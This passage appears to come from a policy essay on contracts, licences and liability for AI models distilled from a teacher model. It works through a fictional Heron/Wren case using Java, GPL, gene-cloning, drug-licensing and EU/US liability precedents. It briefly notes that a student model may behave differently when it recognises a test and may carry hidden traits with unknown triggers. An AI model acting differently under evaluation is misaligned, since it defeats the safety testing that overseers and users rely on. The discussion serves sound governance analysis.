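### Java's compatibility tests

Sun Microsystems designed Java in the 1990s so that one program could run on any kind of computer. This works only if every company's version of Java behaves the same way, so Sun required its licensees' versions to pass a suite of compatibility tests. Licensees could change Sun's code as long as their versions still passed.

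Microsoft licensed Java from Sun in 1996. Sun sued the next year, alleging that Microsoft's version failed the compatibility tests and led programmers to write software that ran only on Windows. A court ordered Microsoft to fix its products. In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that Sun would probably prove its case, but set the order aside because the lower court hadn't decided whether the compatibility terms limited the copyright licence itself or were separate promises. If they limited the licence, a product that failed the tests infringed Sun's copyright; otherwise, Microsoft had only broken a contract. US courts at the time were quick to stop sales of products that infringed copyright.

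The lower court decided that they were separate promises, though it restored much of its order under unfair-competition law. The companies settled in 2001. Microsoft paid $20 million and gave up its licence, but could keep shipping its outdated version of Java for seven years.

A distillation contract should settle this question in its wording. If the contract says that the developer of Wren, the fictional student described earlier, "shall test" the model, a developer who skips the test has broken a promise but may still have the right to release Wren. If the contract says that the developer may release Wren only after it passes the test, the developer has no right to release it if it fails.

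The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that publishes free software, had a different problem with the tests. Its volunteers wrote their own version of Java, called Harmony. InfoQ (2007) reported that by April 2007 Harmony had more than 95% of the programming functions in Java 5 and could run common programs. Sun's terms required Apache to prove that Harmony was compatible with Java, and Apache needed Sun's test kit to do so.

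Sun offered the kit with "field of use" restrictions, which limit what users can do with the tested software. eWeek's example is a rule that products based on Harmony can't run on mobile devices. Apache lets people use its software for anything, so it couldn't accept such a rule without rewriting its own licence. In an open letter, the Apache Software Foundation argued that the restrictions protected part of Sun's commercial Java business and broke the agreement Sun had signed on developing Java with other organisations. The foundation's *FAQ* adds that many others already had licences for the kit and that Apache didn't object to Sun charging companies for it.

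Oracle, which bought Sun in 2010, kept the restrictions. That December, *Quick Thoughts on Oracle/Apache and the Java TCK* (headius, 2010) reported that Apache had resigned from the organisation that oversees Java. Apache closed Harmony in 2011. By then Google had built Android partly on Harmony's code without passing Sun's tests, so withholding the kit hadn't stopped untested software from spreading.

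The owner of Heron, Wren's teacher, could use its safety tests the same way, by supplying the harmful test prompts only on the condition that Wren never competes with Heron. If the owner wants commercial limits, the contract should state them separately so that a dispute over them doesn't delay safety testing.

Sun also had leverage through the Java name. As headius explains, an implementation had to pass the tests to count officially as "Java". A trademark owner can enforce such a rule even against code it didn't write. Heron's owner could likewise reserve the phrase "tested against Heron" for students that pass. Meta's naming rule for models trained on Llama's output, by contrast, applies whether or not anyone has tested those models for safety.

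Java's compatibility tests were easier to design than safety tests because the specification gave the correct answer for each one. A programmer who wrote code just to pass them would mostly end up with compatible software. But training a student model on a safety test's prompts may improve little beyond the model's score on that test, so some of the prompts have to stay secret.

### Terms that pass to later models

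Copyleft licences use copyright to attach the same terms to every later version of a program. Under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), published in 1991, anyone may change a program and distribute the result, but a program that contains or derives from the original must carry the same licence. Each recipient gets a licence directly from the original copyright holder, so the terms stay the same however many distributors pass the program on.

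Copyright holders have to enforce the GPL themselves, often after someone spots their code in a product. In 2007 two developers of BusyBox, a collection of small Linux tools, sued Monsoon Multimedia for selling devices that contained BusyBox without offering the source code. Within weeks the company agreed to publish the code, appoint a compliance officer and tell earlier customers about their rights. It had little choice, because it had no right to distribute BusyBox without the licence.

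Copyright gives a teacher's owner much less power over a student that has learned only from the teacher's outputs. Sokhansanj gives two reasons. Distillation doesn't copy the model's software code, which copyright could plausibly protect. The lab doesn't own the outputs either, because under US law an AI system can't be an author, and AI-generated text is protected only if a human contributed enough to it. Even the GPL mostly doesn't cover a program's output, so a novelist who uses a GPL text editor doesn't have to publish the novel under the GPL.

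Responsible-AI licences are meant to cover student models by defining them as derivatives. For example, the licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, bans a list of uses, such as exploiting children or giving medical advice, and requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the same bans. Its definition of a derivative includes a model trained on Stable Diffusion's output to perform similarly. This definition can contractually bind people who accept the licence, but it can't give the licensor copyright in the output.

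Participants in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, debated a similar clause from a draft licence. The initiative maintains the Open Source Definition, the usual test of whether a licence counts as open source. One participant objected that the clause might break the definition's rule against restricting other software, and compared it to a graphics program whose maker set conditions on every image its users created. Another replied that the clause covers only a new model that depends on the licensed one, and only if the developer accepted the licence when downloading the original.

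That reply makes a reasonable case for the clause as a contract, but the same participant concedes that someone who distils through a programming interface or collects published outputs may never have seen the licence, and so never agreed to it. The participant also doubts that the clause would deter many people, because proving that one model came from another is expensive. OpenMDW, a permissive model licence mentioned in the discussion, avoids the problem by setting no conditions on output.

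Suppose Wren's developer publishes its weights, and a start-up that has never dealt with Heron's owner distils Wren into a third model, Finch. The start-up has to follow Heron's safety terms only if Wren's licence repeats them and the start-up accepted that licence. If Wren's developer left the terms out, Heron's owner probably has a claim only against that developer. A fourth company that trains on Finch's answers from a public website may not have accepted any terms.

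Sanctioned distillation can give the owner extra protection under trade-secret law when the owner shares more than text. Sokhansanj considers trade-secret claims weak against ordinary distillers, because anyone with an account can see a model's answers, but says the case would be different for private reasoning or token probabilities. If an owner gives these to a licensed partner in confidence, trade-secret law could help stop the partner from passing them on, but it wouldn't require the student model to refuse anything.

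The bans in responsible-AI licences have a related weakness because they apply to users' conduct rather than the model's behaviour. A student that answers every harmful request could comply with such a licence as long as nobody used it for a banned purpose. Stable Diffusion's public code included a filter for explicit images, which users could switch off. To preserve safety, the terms that pass from Wren to Finch should also require Finch's developer to test the model, report the results and name its teacher.

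### Safety rules in the gene-cloning licences

The licences for gene cloning show how a safety condition can weaken before anyone signs the licence. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California reported a way to join DNA from different sources and copy it in bacteria. Many biologists worried that someone might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines, but these covered only research the NIH funded, so private companies could ignore them.

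Stanford was applying for a patent on the technique, and Niels Reimers, who ran its licensing office, saw a way to bring companies under the guidelines. In a later interview, *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents* (Reimers, 1998), he recalled planning a clause that would require companies to follow the guidelines and send the government evidence that they had.

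Reimers doubted from the start how much this could achieve. In *Licensing Plan*, a confidential draft from May 1976, Reimers (1976) wrote that Stanford could not "legislate morality" through a licence, stop a company from doing dangerous research or prevent an accident. He did expect licensing to discourage some hazardous work, because a company would be unwise to fund a long research programme without knowing it could get the rights to sell the product. He also proposed asking each company, before granting a licence, to show that it understood the hazards and to agree to take precautions.

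Stanford asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to review its patent policy, and the agency sought outside opinions. Its options ranged from discouraging patents altogether to approving each licence on conditions such as compliance with the guidelines. According to the NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977), most industry commenters could accept using patents to require compliance but had reservations about making it mandatory. Several commenters called enforcement through licences "awkward at best" and only a temporary solution. The agency concluded that licence conditions were not an adequate substitute for legislation, but Congress never passed the law it was considering.

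The agency also didn't want to enforce the guidelines against companies, so Stanford, as Reimers recalled, softened the clause to require only that companies make efforts to follow the guidelines. If Heron's contract sends Wren's test results to a government institute, the parties should first confirm that the institute has agreed to review them and will act on a failure.

Stanford also had limited bargaining power. Until it announced its terms in 1981, almost anyone could use the technique without a licence or royalties (GEN, 2011). Reimers set the first royalty on finished products at only 0.5%, and said several companies would have refused a licence at a higher rate. He compared the licence to a tax, since the companies already had the technique. Stanford might have had trouble requiring expensive safety work as well.

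Stanford's patent applied to everyone who used the technique in the United States, including companies that had never signed anything, but Stanford couldn't take the knowledge away. Heron's owner has no comparable right over every student, but it can refuse to supply answers or probabilities. Its bargaining power is therefore greatest before it delivers the data and falls sharply once Wren is trained. The contract could divide delivery into stages, with the next batch of data due only after Wren's developer has supplied its records and early test results. This should be especially easy in on-policy distillation, where the developer needs the teacher throughout training.

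### Approved quality and audits in medicine licences

The Medicines Patent Pool, a non-profit in Geneva, obtains rights from companies that own drug patents and grants licences to generic manufacturers. The Medicines Patent Pool (2026) reports that its licences benefit 148 countries. The licences are a useful model for a distillation contract because the pool publishes them.

The Medicines Patent Pool's *Licence Agreement* (2023) covers cabotegravir, a ViiV Healthcare drug that prevents and treats HIV. With limited exceptions, a manufacturer may sell the drug only if it has approval both in the country of sale and from either the World Health Organization or a regulator with recognised high standards. Several of the agreement's terms would suit a licence for a student model.

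| Term for cabotegravir | Possible term for a student |
|---|---|
| No sales before approval, with limited exceptions | No release before an independent tester reports a pass |
| Immediate notice if an official quality audit finds major problems | Immediate notice if an outside safety test finds major problems |
| Reports every quarter, with sales by country and purchaser | Reports every quarter on updates, incidents and where the student runs |
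| A route for requesting ViiV's own product for comparison studies | Access to the exact teacher version for side-by-side tests |
| Packaging that looks different from ViiV's and names the licence | A model card that names the teacher and doesn't present the student as equivalent |
| Prior approval of each local distributor | Prior approval of each company that may modify or distil the student |

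The manufacturer is as responsible for its approved distributors' actions as for its own, and the pool can withdraw approval from any distributor that breaks the terms. This is stricter than copying a list of banned uses into the next licence, because it gives the manufacturer, as the original licensee, a reason to supervise its distributors.

The agreement also defines safety information broadly, to include side effects, overdoses, use for unapproved purposes and failure to produce the expected benefit. A distillation contract could use a similarly broad definition of an incident, so that the developer reports needless refusals and unexpected uses as well as harmful answers.

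The Medicines Patent Pool can also audit its licensees. Its *MPP Policy on Contract Compliance Audit Rights* (2018) calls for independent auditors to routinely check one or two licensees a year. At that rate, checking 20 licensees would take 10 to 20 years, so the pool also needs audits prompted by signs of trouble. It starts one if a company's reports contain major or repeated inconsistencies, a third party makes a credible complaint, there is reasonable suspicion that drugs are leaving the licensed countries, or the patent owner shows good cause.

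In a distillation contract, an unexplained difference between the owner's log of answers and the student's provenance record should similarly trigger an audit. A credible report from an outside researcher that the student complies with dangerous requests should also trigger one. The owner shouldn't be able to demand unlimited audits without giving a reason, particularly if it competes with the developer.

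For a minor breach, the pool gives notice and asks for future compliance. For a material breach, it gives the manufacturer a chance to fix the problem under the licence's terms, and it ends the licence at once only where the licence requires this. Audit results stay confidential because they may contain business secrets. A hospital that buys Wren would need some of this information, so auditors could publish whether Wren passed, the version they tested and any uncorrected failures, but not its prompts.

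The pool can rely on WHO and established regulators to judge whether a drug is good enough, because they have inspectors, manufacturing standards and the power to keep a drug off the market. No authority does this for distilled models, so the parties would have to choose both the standard and the tester. The pool also doesn't sell cabotegravir, whereas Heron's owner may sell a product that competes with Wren. An independent organisation that licensed several teachers on the owners' behalf would have less reason to favour one seller, though it would still need labs willing to join.

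### Showing that a changed drug is still comparable

Biological drugs are harder to copy than cabotegravir, a small molecule that a chemist can reproduce exactly. Most modern biological drugs are large proteins made by living cells, and a different cell line, temperature or purification step can change a protein's shape, the sugars attached to it or the impurities that remain. The manufacturing process therefore partly defines the drug, as the training process partly defines a student model.

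Even a small change to a drug's formulation can cause serious harm. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, a hormone drug for anaemia, replaced its stabiliser, human albumin, with another ingredient. Over the next few years, doctors reported more than 170 Eprex patients who had almost stopped producing red blood cells because their antibodies attacked both the drug and their own hormone. Researchers have disagreed about the cause. One theory is that the new ingredient drew chemicals out of rubber parts in the syringes. The reaction was so rare that it became apparent only after many people had used the drug.

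Under the international guideline ICH Q5E, published by the European Medicines Agency as *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005), a manufacturer that changes how it makes a biological drug must show that the old and new versions are "highly similar", though not necessarily identical. It must also show that it knows enough about the drug to be confident that any differences won't make it less safe or effective.

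The manufacturer does the cheapest studies first. Under the European Medicines Agency (2007) guideline, it begins with laboratory studies of the product's quality, then adds non-clinical studies, such as tests in animals, and studies in people if necessary. A student model might similarly be tested first on fixed prompts, then with simulated agent tasks and expert attacks, and then in a limited release. The guideline's possible outcomes also apply fairly well to student models.

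| Result of comparing the two drugs | What the manufacturer does | A similar result for a student |
|---|---|---|
| Highly similar, in tests sensitive enough to find relevant differences | Treats them as comparable | Same refusals in a large test on the full agreed range |
| Apparently similar, but the tests may miss relevant differences | Considers more tests, or studies in animals or people | Same refusal rate on only 300 prompts |
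| Some differences, but good evidence that they are harmless | Can treat them as comparable | Shorter refusals on the same requests |
| Some differences, with possible harm | Considers studies in animals or people | Same overall refusal rate, but different requests refused |
| Large differences | Can't treat them as comparable | Attack success rate of 10% against the teacher's 2% |

Several of the guideline's details would improve a distillation contract. The European Medicines Agency recommends measuring an important property with more than one method where appropriate, each based on a different principle. To measure refusal, a developer could combine a language model's ratings of answers, human checks and logs from simulated tools. Two language models from the same family may make the same mistakes when rating the same answers.

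A drug company's routine batch tests aren't normally enough to judge a process change, because the company chose them to confirm quality rather than to describe the product fully. A model developer's usual release benchmark has the same limitation. The guideline also recommends checking whether existing tests still work on the changed product and adding new ones where they don't. For example, a student model that writes much shorter answers than its teacher may need a new grading rule.

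Manufacturers should also look for gradual drift over a series of changes. A result that meets the agreed limit but falls outside the product's usual range may need more study, and manufacturers generally shouldn't widen the limit without a good reason. For a student model, this means keeping the results of every earlier version and investigating an unusual fall in refusals even if the latest version still passes. The parties also shouldn't loosen the non-inferiority margin after seeing the result.

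The guideline also counts an improvement as a difference. If a process change makes a drug substantially more effective, the old and new versions may not count as comparable, though the regulator could still approve the new one. Similarly, a student that refuses dangerous requests far more often than its teacher should get its own assessment, because it may also refuse harmless ones more often.

These rules assume that one manufacturer can directly compare the drug before and after a change. A biosimilar is a rival company's close copy of an approved biological drug. Its maker develops its own cell line and process, usually without access to the original company's records, so it must make a fuller comparison. A student is more like a biosimilar than a modified batch, because it has different weights and often a different base model and size. But a licensed developer, unlike most biosimilar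 makers, can get the owner's records and tests.

Regulators may ask biosimilar makers for fewer human trials as laboratory methods improve. In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dropping large comparative trials for many biosimilars, partly because laboratory analysis can often detect differences that those trials would miss. The proposal depended on years of research into which measurable differences affect patients.

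There is no agreed equivalent assay, or set of measurements, for model safety. Even Budathoki and colleagues' refusal tests gave widely different results for the same student. It is also unclear how a 1-percentage-point increase in attack success rate would affect the number of people who cause real harm. Sokhansanj suggests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation should study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them. Until researchers know more, a high safety score is a weaker reason to skip later tests than a good laboratory result is for a drug. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a protein can't do.

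A distillation contract therefore has to name its own tests, graders and thresholds. It also needs a way to replace them, because a test that is useful when the parties sign may be too easy or widely leaked two years later. An independent panel could choose the replacements, so that neither company can pick a test that favors it.

### Withdrawing permission

Ending a licence has limited effect on copies that people already have. Microsoft could keep shipping its old Java for years after it lost its licence. Under the GPL, a distributor that breaks the terms can lose its rights, but its customers keep theirs if they follow the licence. A distillation contract might need a similar rule to protect a hospital that bought Wren in good faith. But if Wren turned out to be dangerous, the hospital would have to stop using it too.

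Drug companies can do more to withdraw a faulty product. When a regulator finds a faulty batch, the manufacturer can use batch numbers to trace it, ask pharmacies to return it and stop further supplies. Some patients may already have taken the drug, but the remaining stock eventually runs out or expires. A model file doesn't run out, because anyone who has it can copy it perfectly.

The effect of withdrawal on a student depends on who controls the student's weights. If Wren runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off within minutes. If it runs on phones, the developer can send an update, though phones that stay offline will keep the old version. If the weights are public, Heron's owner can end the developer's licence and ask websites to remove the file, but can't delete other people's copies or the students they have already distilled from those copies.

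Under Stable Diffusion's licence, the licensor reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Neither term gave the licensor any technical control over a file on someone else's computer. A licensor can more easily withdraw the right to use the name, future updates and further access to the teacher, but an attacker who already has the weights doesn't need them.

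Temporary suspension is useful only while the developer still controls the student. If a fault poses little immediate danger, Heron's owner could give the developer 30 days after notice to correct it, as version 3 of the GPL does for first-time violators. If the student is found to help with weapons, the contract should require the developer to suspend it at once.

Permission to publish the student's weights should be decided separately from permission to offer it as a service. The developer could run Wren on its own servers for several months, correct the faults that users and auditors find, and publish the weights only after further tests on fine-tuned copies. Some faults will still appear later, so the test for publication should assume that nobody can withdraw the model once it is published.

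## Who is liable when a distilled model causes harm

In a hypothetical case set in 2027, a woman in Spain asks her phone's assistant whether her father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant is Wren, the fictional student distilled from Heron under licence, and it tells her that this is safe. Her father takes ibuprofen for a week and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding, a well-known danger of combining the two drugs. The phone and this version of Wren both went on sale in the EU in 2027.

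Three companies could be responsible: Heron's owner, Wren's developer, and the phone maker, which installed Wren and wrote its system prompt. The mistake could have arisen in four ways. Wren might have picked it up from Heron in distillation. Heron might answer correctly, while Wren acquired only a confident tone. Wren might have answered correctly until its developer trained it further. Or the phone maker's prompt, which calls for short answers without disclaimers, might have made Wren leave out the warning.

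The companies can investigate by asking each version the same question 1,000 times. The table gives invented figures for the share of answers that would call the combination safe in each case.

| Origin of the mistake | Heron | Wren after distillation | Wren after further training | Wren with the phone maker's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Transfer | 1% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
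| Further training | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Deployment | 1% | 1% | 1% | 25% |

This comparison works only if someone has kept every version, so the contract should require that. Real results may also be less clear. If the rate rose from 1% to 8%, then 15%, then 25%, several companies would have contributed. If the mistake was passed on as a hidden trait, the training text would look harmless, and the comparison would be the main evidence.

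### What the companies can settle by contract

A warranty is a promise that something is true, with compensation if it isn't. Heron's owner can reasonably warrant that its safety report covers the exact version of Heron it supplied, that the report includes every serious fault the owner knew about, and that the owner didn't alter the answers it delivered. The owner can't reasonably warrant that Wren will be safe, because it doesn't train Wren. Wren's developer can warrant that it used only permitted data and tested the version it released.

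An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, usually including legal costs, if an outsider sues. The indemnities could follow the table: Heron's owner would pay for mistakes in Heron's answers, Wren's developer for mistakes from transfer or further training, and the phone maker for mistakes from its prompt. The contract also needs a default payer for cases where nobody can establish the cause. Wren's developer is the natural choice, since it decided that Wren was ready for release.

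Most companies will also want a cap on what they owe each other. Suppose a mistake that came from Heron injures 100 people, and their claims total €30 million. If the contract caps the indemnity from Heron's owner at the €5 million licence fee, Wren's developer has to pay the other €25 million. The cap shouldn't apply if the owner knew about the fault and hid it, or the owner would have little reason to report faults.

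An indemnity from a company with no money is worthless, so the contract should also require insurance. This may be hard to buy, because since January 2026 US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI harms from ordinary liability policies by adding standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk. The contract should therefore require a policy that expressly covers injuries caused by a model's answers, with proof of coverage every year.

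The audits discussed earlier help establish whether a warranty was true. Incident notices limit the damage, because other students of Heron may be giving the same advice. They also help a company keep its insurance coverage, since an insurer may refuse a claim reported late. A company may fear that a notice will be read as an admission of fault, so the contract should state that it isn't one.

### Why the contract doesn't bind the father

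The father signed nothing and may never have heard of Heron. The companies can agree on how to divide the cost of his injury, but they can't reduce what they legally owe him. His daughter couldn't give away his rights when she accepted the phone's terms of use.

If Wren's developer went bankrupt, he could still sue the phone maker and perhaps Heron's owner. The €5 million cap would limit the owner's liability to the developer, but not to him.

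### The new EU product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers software, whether run on a device or in the cloud. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, still governs older products. Substantially modifying an older model after that date could bring it under the new rules, because the law then treats it as a new product.

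| Defendant | Basis of the father's claim | Its most promising defence |
|---|---|---|
| Wren's developer | It made defective software | Someone else caused the defect later, outside its control |
| Phone maker | It sold a phone with a defective component | Wren was as safe as the public could expect |
| Heron's owner | It made a defective component, if Heron's output counts as one | The output was information, or Wren's design caused the defect |

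To win against the developer and the phone maker, the father has to show that Wren was less safe than the public could expect, that he was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. He doesn't have to work out which of the four origins is right. The origin matters mainly when the companies divide the cost.

Wren's developer might argue that bad advice is information, which the directive excludes. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a dangerous health tip didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. But the new directive expressly includes AI systems as software, and a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected harmful behaviour. The father therefore has a much better case than the newspaper's reader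 did, though no court has yet settled the point.

The claim against Heron's owner is harder. A component can be intangible, or even a raw material, but it must be integrated into the product or connected to it. Wren's weights don't contain Heron's answers, and the answers look like information. The claim would be much stronger if Wren had started from a pruned copy of Heron's weights, or if the phone passed difficult questions to Heron. The father could also sue for negligence under national law, but he would have to prove that the owner was careless.

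Putting the owner's name on the product could also make the owner liable. A company is liable as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by letting others put its name or trademark on a product. The label "tested against Heron" probably wouldn't have this effect, but calling the assistant "Heron Mini" might. Meta's naming rule for models trained on Llama's output looks risky for the same reason.

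Heron's correct answer to the same question would be useful evidence that Wren was defective, particularly if the developer had advertised Wren as equally safe. It wouldn't be enough on its own, because a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

### Later changes and substantial modification

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence is much weaker for software that the manufacturer can still update. Wren's developer remains liable if it caused the mistake with an update or failed to supply an update needed for safety.

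Publishing the weights changes this, because other companies can then modify Wren outside the developer's control. A company that substantially modifies Wren and supplies the result commercially becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no test of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee.
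- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Under the first condition, if Wren's developer predicts in its risk assessment that customers will fine-tune Wren for medical questions, that fine-tuning may not count as substantial, and the developer may remain responsible. A less thorough assessment could therefore leave the developer better off, although it would also make the developer easier to accuse of carelessness.

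The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it didn't change. This makes sense for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag. It is hard to apply to a neural network, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals on unrelated subjects. The modifier would need to show that the original Wren made the same mistake about as often.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If Heron were such a model, the father would have no claim against its owner under the directive, but he could still sue the companies that used it in a commercial product.

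### Evidence and shared liability

Once the father has shown that his claim is plausible, the court must order the companies he is suing to disclose relevant evidence. The European Parliament and Council intended this to include new documents that a company has to compile from its records. The court can protect trade secrets, but a company can't simply refuse to show its provenance record. If it fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

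This duty applies to defendants. If the father sues only Wren's developer, national law decides whether he can get Heron's logs from the owner. His lawyer therefore has a reason to sue the owner too. The owner could reduce the risk of being sued by promising in the contract to give the developer any logs a court might need.

The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the father shows that it is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The companies can try to rebut the presumption, and good test records would be their best evidence.

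A company isn't liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. That defence would fail for the mistake about ibuprofen, which a basic test of drug interactions would have found. The defence is more plausible for a hidden trait with an unknown trigger. Member states can restrict it for some products.

If several companies are liable, the father can recover the full amount from any of them, and that company can then seek a contribution from the others. The directive makes an exception to help small software companies. If Wren's developer is small enough, the phone maker can agree in advance not to seek a contribution from it. That agreement doesn't affect the father's claim.

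### Who is the provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission decides which company is the provider. The guidelines aren't binding and don't apply to liability law, so a company could be liable for the harm without being a provider, or be a provider without being liable.

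A model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP). For many language models, training compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. If Wren's developer trained its 3-billion-parameter base on 10 trillion tokens, the total is $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Wren is then a new general-purpose model and its developer is the provider. The developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

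If the developer instead took the same base from another company, it counts as a modifier, and normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP here. Training twice on 2 million answers of 500 tokens each takes about $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or one 5,000th of the original compute. The developer therefore isn't a provider under this test, although Wren may behave exactly as it did in the first case.

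If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, or a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP if the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and even then they need to document only their own changes. A modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model must also meet the stricter safety duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to track small modifications, because together they could amount to a new model.

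The compute figure is only an indicator of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric et al., 2025) points out that a modification can change a model's risks without using much compute, and cites Hacker and Holweg's argument that distillation is a substantial modification.

That argument makes sense for the student's base model, which distillation changes, but not for the teacher, whose weights stay the same. A student trained from random weights is a new model, while one trained from somebody else's base is a modified version of that base. Whether the modification is significant should depend on tests before and after distillation.

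The guidelines may treat a company's distillation of its own model differently. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so they count any later development from the same large pre-training run, by the provider or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The compute rules also leave a gap for powerful students. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk. When adding up a student's compute, a developer includes the compute used to generate private training data, even for discarded answers, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A student could therefore learn dangerous skills from a very large teacher and stay well below the threshold. CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, warns that distillation may make compute a poor proxy for risk. *AI model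 providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold in April 2026. The Commission can designate a smaller model individually, but only after someone notices what the model can do.

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act's rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of certain products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The delay affects compensation because a product is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the injury in question. Until the high-risk rules apply, the father has fewer such rules to rely on.

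Under the Commission's draft guidance, a system that its provider describes as broadly useful can count as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses. Wren's developer could add an exclusion to its terms, but the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warns that restrictions in usage terms may not be enough.

### Liability in the United States

If the father lived in the United States, state law would decide most of his claim. He could argue that Wren had a defective design, that its developer failed to warn users, or that a company was negligent. US courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. After two readers relied on a mushroom guide and needed liver transplants, a federal appeals court held in 1991 that the guide wasn't a product.

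Courts may treat chatbots differently. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the companion chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The judge also let her proceed against Google as an alleged component maker. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

Under a widely used US rule, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participates in integrating it and the integration makes the product defective. The second condition could discourage the help that would make a student safer. If Heron's owner only sells answers, it can say that it took no part in building Wren. If it also chooses refusal examples, scores Wren's answers and reviews its tests, the father's lawyer can argue that it substantially participated.

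Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

State laws on frontier AI mostly don't apply to student models. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, over 500 times Wren's total. The count includes the original training and later modifications, but the law doesn't mention a teacher's training. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law may cover Heron's owner, but it concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

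New York came closer to regulating student models. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that were distilled from a frontier model and cost more than $5 million in compute. Later amendments made the act more like California's law. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, its safety framework and incident reporting duties will apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They therefore won't apply to a small developer like Wren's, whether or not the distillation clause survived.

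Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A licensee could ask Heron's owner for the audit results. California and New York enforce their laws through penalties paid to the state, which wouldn't compensate the father.

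### Brand-name and generic drugs

US courts have faced a similar problem with generic drugs, which are legal copies of other companies' brand-name drugs and must carry the same warnings. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients who had developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug sued its makers for inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court rejected the claims five to four, because federal law didn't allow the generic makers to strengthen the warnings on their own.

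That left some patients with nobody to sue over a bad warning unless the brand-name company could be liable for a drug it hadn't sold. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), California's Supreme Court held that it could. A pregnant woman had taken a generic asthma drug to prevent early labour, and her twins were born with brain damage. The family argued that Novartis had known of the danger and should have updated the warning. The court reasoned that Novartis controlled the warning's wording and could foresee that generic makers would have to copy it. The court also held, by four votes to three, that the family could sue even though Novartis had sold the brand six years before the woman took the drug.

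Most US courts that have considered whether a brand-name drug company is liable for harm caused by a generic copy have held that it isn't, generally because the company neither made nor sold the copy. Massachusetts allowed such claims in 2018, but only if the brand-name company was reckless.

The reasoning in *Mensing* doesn't excuse Wren's developer because, unlike a generic maker, it can test its model and change its answers. Heron's owner would resemble Novartis more closely if the contract required the developer to copy Heron's medical answers unchanged. The usual objection to making the brand-name company pay is also weaker here, since Heron's owner chose its licensee and earns a fee.

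*T.H.* also suggests a sensible duty for the owner after it stops selling Heron. If the owner later learns that Heron gives dangerous advice about warfarin, it may be the only company that knows which student models to check, so it should have to warn their developers even if their licences have ended.

### Which company should pay

The argument for making Wren's developer pay is that it chose the base model, saw the test results and decided to release Wren, so it could have prevented most of the possible mistakes. It also earns money from each sale. But the developer may be a small company that can't pay, and it can't easily find a fault that the owner has concealed.

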